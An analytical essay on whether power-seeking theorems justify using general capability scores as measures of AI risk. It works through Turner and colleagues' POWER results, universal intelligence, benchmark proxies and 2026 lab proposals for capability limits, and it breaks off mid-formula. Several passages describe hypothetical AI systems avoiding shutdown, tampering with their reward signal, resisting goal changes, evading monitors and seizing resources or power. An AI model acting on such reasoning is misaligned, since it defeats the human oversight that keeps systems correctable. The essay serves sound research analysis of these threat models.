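# Do power-seeking theorems make general capability a measure of AI risk?

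## The argument from power-seeking theorems to capability as a measure of risk

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that maximise reward. Roughly, they show that for most goals such an agent could have, the best plan is to keep its options open, which usually means staying switched on. Researchers proved them to make an old dispute in AI safety more precise. Some people expect highly intelligent machines to grab power whatever their goals are, while others think this fear comes from imagining machines as human.

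The theorems concern ideal agents, which always choose the best plan, unlike real AI systems. If the results also held for real systems, a general performance measure, meaning a score for how well one agent does across a wide range of tasks, might also measure danger. A system with a higher score would be better at pursuing goals, and better pursuit of goals would bring more power-seeking.

AI companies have begun to discuss limits on scores of roughly this kind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want labs to agree on how smart AI may get, with safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss as the measure, which tracks how well a language model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring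 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the loss curve of a rival company, Anthropic, and warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code, solve science problems and be honest and harmless, so two models with the same loss could have learned to behave very differently. Pachocki need not think that a low loss makes a model dangerous, but a limit on a general score makes sense only if the score is related to danger, and the theorems offer one account of how it might be.

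### A robot, two rooms and an off switch

In a simple example, a robot is in a hallway with three exits. One leads to a kitchen, one to a workshop, and one to a switch that turns the robot off for good. The robot can stay in either room or walk between them, but it can't return to the hallway.

The robot is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. The robot can be in one of four states: hallway, kitchen, workshop or off. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and at every step the robot receives the number for its current state. In this example, the kitchen is worth 2, the workshop 1 and the other two states 0, and the robot has a hundred steps once it leaves the hallway.

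A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. "Enter the workshop and stay there" is a policy, and it earns 100. Starting in the kitchen and alternating between the rooms earns 150. Going to the kitchen and staying earns 200, which no other policy beats, so that is the optimal policy for this reward function. (If chance played a part, say because a door sometimes jammed, the comparison would be between expected totals.)

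The optimal policy depends on the numbers. If the off state is worth 3, the robot does best to press the switch at once. Survival is optimal more often because the layout has two rooms and only one off state, not because optimality itself favours survival. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the kitchen, the workshop and the off state in six ways. The off state gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, a room is worth the most, so the optimal policy leaves the switch alone. With twenty rooms, pressing the switch would be optimal in only one of every 21 arrangements.

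The theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) generalises this sort of count, and the paper's running example is a slightly richer version of the same floor plan. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states where the agent has more of that ability. From the kitchen, the robot can still do well under many reward functions. Once it is off, it does well only if the off state is valuable. By this definition, the robot seeks power just by walking into the kitchen, so the term need not imply anything sinister.

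### Instrumental convergence

The informal idea is older than the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for a 2008 conference, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's talk at the conference, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), used the example of a chess-playing robot.

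Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, later restates the example step by step. The robot's utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function scores states, counts only chess games won against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so any plan that lets someone pull the plug scores badly, and a robot that maximises its score will pick a plan that prevents it. The robot also has reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its search for moves, and money, which would pay for chess books and tutors. Theft would not lower its score, because the utility function has no term for theft. The robot would also resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, since that would mean less chess.

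In the talk, Omohundro argues that we should expect real systems to reason this consistently because inconsistency wastes resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using time and energy to end up where it began. A system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to find and remove such faults, and in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks.

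In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea "instrumental convergence" and stated it more carefully. Obtaining certain means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and doesn't imply wisdom or decency.

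Bostrom's version allows more exceptions than Omohundro's, which is closer to universal. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little reason to become smarter, and an agent whose rivals have already taken everything may have nothing left to acquire. But modest goals are less of a safeguard than they seem, because an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

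Bostrom's statement moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this move needs its own defence. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but someone who also cares about other people, fairness and the law won't necessarily rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of arrest. Even if an agent does seek some power, it may not seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls the claim that agents will seek that much power "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and holds that the leading arguments for it fail.

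### Capability, propensity and risk

The bank example depends on the difference between capability and propensity. Capability is what a system can do if it tries, or if someone makes it try. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Catastrophic potential is how much large-scale harm it could cause, whatever its propensity. Risk is expected harm, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results.

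Systems with the same capability and catastrophic potential can differ in expected harm. In a hypothetical example, systems A and B are equally capable, and either could kill 1,000 people by bringing down a regional power grid. The chance of doing so within a year is 1 in 10,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B, so the expected number of deaths is 0.1 for A and 10 for B. A third system, C, is as likely to attack as B but could only disable one hospital's network, killing ten people. Its expected number of deaths is 0.1, the same as A's, though A could kill a hundred times as many people. Systems with the same general capability can also differ in catastrophic potential. Two systems might have the same average score on a hundred tasks, one because it is superb at geometry and the other because it is superb at designing viruses.

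A score for success might also miss propensity because the chance of success on a task only rises with capability, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious system takes the certain $10, a reckless one takes the chance of $500, and a system somewhere between them picks the best bet, the chance of $30. In tests on six families of language models, propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

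Actual models show the mismatch too. On *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark for the tendency to use dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet showed a much lower propensity than most models with higher ratings for general quality. Across the models compared, the correlation between quality and safety was only about 0.10. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, calls for testing both a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them. Evaluators need to know the propensity to judge how likely the capabilities are to cause harm.

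### The four premises

If capability reliably brought the propensity to seek power along with it, evaluators could measure one and infer the other. The argument for thinking so is a reconstruction, with parts from Omohundro, Bostrom and the theorems:

1. Optimal policies for most reward functions seek power, and universal agents, which do well across all computable environments, take control of the process that delivers their reward.
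2. Trained AI systems resemble these agents closely enough for the results to carry over.
3. The higher a system's general score, the stronger its tendency to seek power.
4. The power that such a system would seek is enough for catastrophe.

Therefore, general scores track catastrophic potential.

Premise 1 combines two separate bodies of theory. A simple early version of the part about reward appears in Omohundro's talk. The chess robot has an internal counter that records its wins, and if its utility function is to make that counter as large as possible, it can raise the counter directly instead of playing chess.

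Premise 2 applies the mathematical results to real machines. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", and they leave extending their results to learned, real-world policies for future work. Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems correct their own irrationality is one reason to expect the results to extend to those policies.

The score first appears in premise 3, which draws on Bostrom's remark that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons. For example, an unintelligent agent whose sole goal is to calculate digits of pi might never notice that other people's computers could help, but an intelligent one would. Premise 3 also requires the agent to act on such reasons, and to do so more strongly as its score rises. Thorstad's distinction between what is useful to an agent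 and what it pursues applies here again.

The standard illustration of premise 4 is again Bostrom's pi-calculating agent. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, including humans. It might cooperate with people for years, then stop as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. This behavior is far more extreme than a robot's preference for the kitchen over being switched off, and premise 4 requires an inference from one to the other.

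Joseph Carlsmith's better-known argument for existential risk, which Thorstad sets out, is different. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. He argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to deploy. On his account, some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith needs only a few systems to go badly wrong, so a reader could accept every step and still think that a general capability score is a poor guide to which systems will.

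### Three strengths of the conclusion

The conclusion of the four-premise argument is about catastrophic potential, meaning what a system could do, but premises 1 to 3 are about what systems tend to do. A system with no tendency to seek power might still have enormous catastrophic potential if someone ordered it to do harm. So the claim that scores track catastrophic potential could mean several things, which don't all need the same premises.

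The weakest version of the claim is that a general capability score sets an upper limit on the harm a system can do. Large-scale harm is difficult to cause, so a system that does badly at nearly everything can't cause much of it, while a system with a high score may or may not be dangerous. This version assumes nothing about tendencies, so it doesn't need premises 1, 2 and 3. It needs only the part of premise 4 that says a capable enough system could gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. It also needs an assumption missing from the list, that no system can score low overall and yet excel at the one ability needed to cause the harm. A sound upper limit would be valuable because direct tests don't supply one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could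 do. This version of the claim could be enough to support a cap of the kind Pachocki proposes.

Ranking systems by expected harm also requires an assumption about how likely each system is to do harm. Suppose a new model could do twice as much harm as its predecessor but is only a third as likely to do it. Its expected harm is two-thirds of the old figure, so the more capable model is safer. Under premise 3, the tendency rises with the score, which rules out such cases, and premises 1 and 2 are the reason to believe premise 3. A weaker premise would be enough, because the ranking would still hold if the tendency fell as scores rose, provided it fell more slowly than the potential harm grew. Premise 4 matters less for a ranking, which can be correct even if none of the systems could cause a catastrophe.

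The strongest claim is that a high score alone is enough to make a system dangerous, whoever trained it and whatever they trained it to do. This claim requires all four premises, and it requires a stronger form of premise 1 than the theorems provide, because "most" allows exceptions. In the hallway, two of the six ways of assigning the rewards send the robot straight to the switch. A developer who could reliably choose one of those two would have an optimal robot that turns itself off. A defender of the strongest claim has to explain why developers could not do the same with a real system.

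## How performance across all environments is measured

Premise 3 of the argument is that a system's tendency to seek power rises with its general score, so the argument depends on having such a score. There is an exact score that covers every environment a computer could simulate, but no computer can calculate it. Companies and regulators use rougher scores instead, and these sometimes rank the same two systems differently.

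### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed experts' definitions of intelligence, condensed them into the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula.

In their framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and so on without end. The agent is simply a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. Rewards are never negative, and the total that an environment pays out can't exceed 1. The universal intelligence of a policy, written Υ(π), is:

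Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program could calculate. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is that environment's weight in the sum.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

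Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but we think of 10 as the intelligent answer. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count for more in the score. Complexity isn't the same as difficulty, though, since even an enormously complex environment could give the full reward whatever the agent does.

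The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had described some years earlier. At each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, weights each one by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest weighted average of future reward. The formula for universal intelligence uses the same weighted average, so no policy can score higher than AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general.

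This theory still shapes how some researchers think about progress. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, describe a continuum of machine intelligence with "Universal AI" as its endpoint. If real systems are moving along that continuum, facts about the endpoint might help us predict where they are heading, which is part of the appeal of premise 2.

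### An example with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist. Two are games in which an agent chooses between two levers twice. In one game, each pull of the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell the games apart until it has pulled a lever. The third is a laboratory that gives a reward of 1 for designing a deadly virus. The complexities below are invented, and realistic ones would be far larger.

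| Environment | K | Weight | Learner | Specialist | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever pays | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right lever pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Virus laboratory | 7 | 1/128 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.313 | 0.195 | 0.320 |

The learner tries the left lever, then switches if it gets nothing. It can't design the virus because it has no knowledge of biology. Its score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/128 × 0, or 0.313. The specialist pulls levers at random and averages 0.5 in either game, but it designs the virus every time.

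The best possible policy in this example corresponds to AIXI. Even this policy wastes a pull in the second game, because the games look the same at the start. It pulls left first because the left-lever game is simpler and so has more weight.

The learner scores 60% higher than the specialist, but of the two, only the specialist can make the virus. The best policy can also make it, which raises its score only 2.5% above the learner's. The weights depend on how simple an environment is, not on how much harm an agent could do with the skills that environment requires. If the laboratory were given a realistic complexity, the 2.5% difference would shrink until it was far too small to notice.

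This is a problem even for the weakest version of the argument's conclusion, the one about an upper limit on harm, because a system can have low universal intelligence and still excel at the one ability needed to cause a catastrophe. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it could only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would rank above it.

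### What the formula takes for granted

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent receives reward from the environment as part of what it perceives, and its goal is to get as much reward as possible. The formula does not distinguish the reward from what it was supposed to measure. Suppose an environment contains a judge who marks essays and a cable that carries the marks to the agent. An agent that rewires the cable to deliver top marks forever would get an excellent score under the formula, and may score higher than an agent that writes good essays and leaves the cable alone.

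Universal intelligence is a property of the agent's policy alone. Money, computers, robot arms and internet access all belong to the environment. A copy of a policy on a sealed test machine therefore has the same universal intelligence as a copy with access to a company's servers and bank account, though the second could do much more damage. Turner and colleagues' quantity POWER, by contrast, depends on the state the agent is in. Computation time doesn't affect universal intelligence either, so a policy scores the same whether it needs a century of computation for each move or answers at once.

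An agent's universal intelligence score also depends on both its ability and its willingness to use it. Legg and Hutter set aside the case of an agent that could act intelligently but has no desire to, because its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is reasonable when defining intelligence but less reasonable when measuring danger, because a system that held back during a test would get a low score and might not hold back later.

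The score is an average over possible environments, so a high score doesn't guarantee success in the actual one. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the man has planned from the start to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

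### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter measure every program on one fixed universal computer, the reference machine. They argue that the choice of machine hardly matters. If a translator program lets one machine run another's programs, switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity, and the translator should be short for reasonable machines.

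That is reassuring for a string of a billion bits, but less so for the weights in the formula, which are powers of 2. A difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000, and 100 bits by about 10^30. The simplest environments carry most of the total weight, and a few bits are a large part of their programs.

In the example, suppose a second machine can describe the virus laboratory in one bit, the left-lever game in three and the right-lever game in four. The specialist now scores 0.594 and the learner 0.156, so their ranking has reversed even though neither policy has changed.

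Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They choose a machine whose shortest programs describe environments that give high reward as long as the agent follows that policy, and no reward once it deviates. Similarly, an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is entirely subjective.

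A defender could reply that nobody would pick such a contrived machine, and that ordinary programming languages would give more sensible rankings. That may well be right, but the formula has no rule for telling natural machines from contrived ones, and Premise 3 needs one if universal intelligence is to be its score. How strongly a system tends to seek power depends on the system and its situation, not on the choice of reference machine. So the tendency can't rise with universal intelligence on every machine. At most it could rise with the score on some special machine, and someone would have to say which one and why.

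### Scores in practical use

Since nobody can test a system in every computable environment, evaluators use stand-ins.

One stand-in for performance across all environments combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, into a single index. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The reference note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get roughly half of it right, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. Because the method estimates difficulty and ability together, not every model has to take every benchmark. The index covers only environments that people have built benchmarks for,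 and it doesn't weight them by simplicity or harm.

A second approach measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the estimate was nearly five hours of human work, though the model itself may finish much sooner. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of these task lengths when it studies trends, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

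Perplexity, the third stand-in, measures how well a language model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

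Perplexity has its own version of the reference-machine problem, because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose that a model gives the word "unhappy" a probability of one in four. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 4. If the model reads it as "un" and "happy" and gives each a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, though the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look better than they are. This problem is easier to fix than Leike and Hutter's, because evaluators can measure the loss per character instead of per token. But that doesn't correct for the different test texts the companies use.

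The practical scores can show quite different trends over the same period. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's task lengths sped up by 40% that October. OpenAI's pretraining loss did not start to fall faster until February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the turning point and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

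The likely explanation is that much of the earlier progress came after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the figures, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. It credits the progress between them almost entirely to later training and to the shift to models that reason step by step before answering. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden drop may be an artefact of the measurement.

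### General scores as warning signs

The European Union's AI Act (2024) already uses general capability to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties. The duties apply to models with "systemic risk", including any model with "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators can use benchmarks to decide whether a model qualifies. A model is presumed to qualify if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, though the developer can contest this. Because the definition of high-impact capabilities depends on how capable the most advanced models are, it doesn't correspond to any fixed level of danger.

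The Act uses this test because, according to its preamble, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. The risks listed there include help with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and loss of human control. Loss of control might involve a model that seeks power, but the Act doesn't say that more capable models are more inclined to seek power. The test would make sense even if they were not, since a capable model with many users can do more harm when it fails or someone misuses it.

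OpenAI's November 2026 proposal rests on a theory of where capabilities come from. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, huge amounts of data. On this view, surprising new abilities appear mainly when models get better at compression. Pachocki expects more of them once the logarithm of perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range is a perplexity of about 2.

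Pachocki also expects the main methods of checking models' alignment to get worse, and models to become more aware of being tested. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

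The worry is that evaluators will become unable to find out what models are prone to do just as the models become able to do much more. This argument doesn't depend on capable models being prone to seek power. The proposal therefore treats a low loss as a reason to investigate propensity more closely, whereas if premise 3 were true, we could infer propensity from the score.

Altman and Brockman give a broader justification in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published later the same month. They want to preserve human agency, freedom and control over the future. AI far more capable than people could put human control at risk in several ways, including by seizing power. People might also hand over more and more decisions to systems that did not seek to make them.

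Kaplan's reply starts from a different danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Because researchers are uncertain about alignment, Kaplan writes, this must not happen without human oversight. This argument comes closer to a claim about what AI systems tend to do, because a misaligned system might seek power. But Kaplan's case for oversight requires only uncertainty about whether a system is misaligned, not a prediction that capable systems will be.

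Kaplan's figures are a more direct problem for using perplexity as a limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

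Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to give a lower bound on its capabilities but not an upper bound. Limiting danger requires an upper bound, and a model with a high loss may still become very capable through reinforcement learning.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, draws on Kaplan's reply to argue that a limit would also give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says a developer could probably make a model's perplexity worse while barely hurting the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a rule about pretraining alone is not enough.

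According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single cap on loss with three measurements: a capability index that covers the later stages of training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of them measures propensity, and the first is still a general score. The second tests for a specific dangerous ability, which a general score could easily miss, as it did with the specialist in the virus laboratory.

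## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

The power-seeking half of premise 1 rests mainly on one paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Early versions covered only rewards drawn independently for each state from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues dropped that restriction in the version for the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Their proofs rely on a certain kind of symmetry in the environment.

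### The model

The model is a finite Markov decision process. It has finitely many states and actions, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues fix the environment but leave the reward function open, so that they can study optimal policies across many reward functions.

Their main example is a more detailed version of the robot in the hallway, with furniture added here to make the states easier to name. The robot can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut off permanently. Each room has an entrance, a desk and a window. From the entrance the robot can go to the desk or the window, and then move between the two, but it can never return to the entrance or the hallway. In the right-hand room it can stay at either spot forever, but in the left-hand room it can stay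 only at the desk, and if it goes to the window it must return to the desk on the next step. That makes eight states: the hallway, the off state and three in each room.

The discount rate γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its value. When γ is close to 0, the agent picks its first move almost entirely by the reward one step ahead. As γ approaches 1, the rewards it collects on the way stop mattering, and only its long-run average reward counts.

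A visit distribution records how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way:

f(γ) = Σ γ^t × E[e(t)]

The sum runs over all time steps t, starting from 0. The list e(t) has a 1 for the state the agent is in at time t and a 0 for every other state. E is the expected value, which is needed only if chance is involved.

With γ = 0.9, the policy of going straight to the off state gives the hallway 1 visit and the off state 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 9 visits. The policy of going to the right-hand desk and staying there gives the hallway 1, the entrance 0.9 and the desk 8.1. A policy's value is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. If the reward is 0.6 in the off state, 0.8 at the right-hand desk, 0.1 at the entrance and 0 in the hallway, the first policy has a value of 5.4 and the second 6.57.

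The paper represents an agent's options as visit distributions. From the hallway, the robot has one visit distribution that goes to the off state, four that go left and six that go right. A few of these are never better than all the others. For example, alternating between the right-hand desk and window can't beat staying at whichever is worth more.

### How POWER is defined

Turner and colleagues start from the best total an agent can get from state s under reward function R, written V*(s, γ), which shows how well it can achieve that one goal. Averaging over many reward functions gives a first attempt at a measure of power, but it has two faults. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer do anything about. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent adds up more and more of the future. The final definition fixes both:

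POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. The future steps have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front divides by this total. With γ = 0.9, the total is 9 and the factor is 1/9. POWER is therefore an average reward per future step for an agent that acts optimally under whatever reward function it has.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the off state, the robot gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. From the right-hand desk, the robot can spend its whole future at the desk or the window, whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the right-hand desk has a POWER of 2/3.

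The left-hand desk is in between, because the robot can be at the window only every other step, even if the window is worth more. The desk's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER as those the other leads to. This definition only compares two actions, so it sets no threshold above which an agent counts as power-seeking.

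POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible reward function gave 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state would have the highest POWER. The definition also assumes perfect play, which can give odd results. For example, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. An appendix to the paper suggests replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. An agent's power would then grow as it learns.

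### Keeping options open

To judge whether one room offers at least as many options as the other without choosing particular rewards, Turner and colleagues check whether its set of visit distributions contains a copy of the other room's set. It does if swapping some pairs of states turns every distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set. Counting the distributions isn't enough, because six bad ones could be worth less than four good ones.

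Swapping the two entrances, the two desks and the two windows in the example turns each of the four left-hand options into a right-hand option. For instance, "go to the left-hand desk and stay there" becomes "go to the right-hand desk and stay there", with the same timing. Two right-hand options have no left-hand counterpart, and both involve staying at the window. So the right-hand set contains a copy of the left-hand set, but not the other way round.

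Proposition 6.9 turns this into a result about optimal policies. Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or action a′, and the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′. Then for every discount rate:

POWER after a ≥most POWER after a′

P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal)

An orbit is the set of all reward functions that result from shuffling which state gets which reward. If eight states have eight different rewards, the orbit contains 40,320 reward functions. The symbol ≥most means that, in every orbit, the first quantity is larger for at least as many reward functions as the second is. If we know the reward function exactly, P is 1 when the action is optimal and 0 when it isn't. The same statement holds for shuffled probability distributions over reward functions.

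Each line has a side condition. For POWER, the agent must be unable to return to s after taking a′. For optimality, the agent must have no way to get from s to the states beyond the two actions except by taking one of those actions. The hallway satisfies both, because the robot can't come back and each room has only one way in.

The proof works by pairing reward functions. Take any reward function R under which going left is better than going right. Swap the rewards of the two rooms, entrance for entrance, desk for desk and window for window, and call the result φR. If Left(R) is the most the robot can earn by going left under R, and Right(R) the most it can earn by going right, then:

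Right(φR) ≥ Left(R) > Right(R) ≥ Left(φR)

Right(φR) is at least Left(R) because every left-hand option has a right-hand counterpart, which is worth under φR what the left-hand option was worth under R. Left(φR) is at most Right(R) because each left-hand option is worth under φR what its counterpart was worth under R. The off state keeps its reward, so if it was no better than going left under R, it is no better than going right under φR. Every reward function that makes going left optimal and going right suboptimal therefore has a partner that does the opposite. No two reward functions share a partner, because swapping again restores the original function. So in each orbit, at least as many reward functions make going right optimal as make going left optimal.

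The pairing doesn't work in the other direction, because of the two leftover options. Suppose the right-hand window is worth 1, the left-hand desk 0.7 and everything else 0. A patient robot goes right and stays at the window. After the swap, the left-hand window is worth 1, but the robot can be there only half the time, for an average of 0.5. The right-hand desk is now worth 0.7, so the robot still goes right.

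Proposition 6.9 doesn't rank either room against the off state, though. The robot reaches the off state in one step but must pass through an entrance to reach a desk or a window, so swapping states can't turn one option into the other. Thorstad, who restates the theorems in simplified form, puts shutdown last at every discount rate, which is too strong. Suppose γ is 0.1, four of the eight states are worth 1, and the other four are worth 0. Of the 70 ways to arrange those rewards, switching off is optimal in 35 and going right in only 31, because such an impatient robot gives so much weight to the entrance's reward.

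### Avoiding shutdown

For patient agents, Turner and colleagues have a separate result that ignores what happens before the agent settles into its long-run behavior. A recurrent state distribution gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state over the long run. The robot has six to choose from: always switched off, always at the left-hand desk, always at the right-hand desk, always at the right-hand window, or splitting its time equally between the desk and the window of either room.

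Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, D and D′. If D contains a copy of D′, then:

P(some outcome in D is optimal) ≥most P(some outcome in D′ is optimal)

"Optimal" here means giving the highest average reward over the long run. The theorem also requires that D and D′ share no states with any other outcome worth choosing. Let D be the right-hand room and D′ the off state. Swapping the off state with the right-hand desk turns "off forever" into "at the desk forever", so D contains a copy of D′. Neither shares any states with the left-hand room. A patient robot therefore tends to prefer the right-hand room to being off. The entrance is no longer a problem, because one step doesn't affect a long-run average.

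Corollary 6.14 applies this to any state where the agent could stay forever. If there are at least two such states, then for most reward functions it is at least as likely that the best long-run outcome lies somewhere else as that it lies in any particular one of them. In symbols, where x is "stay in this state forever":

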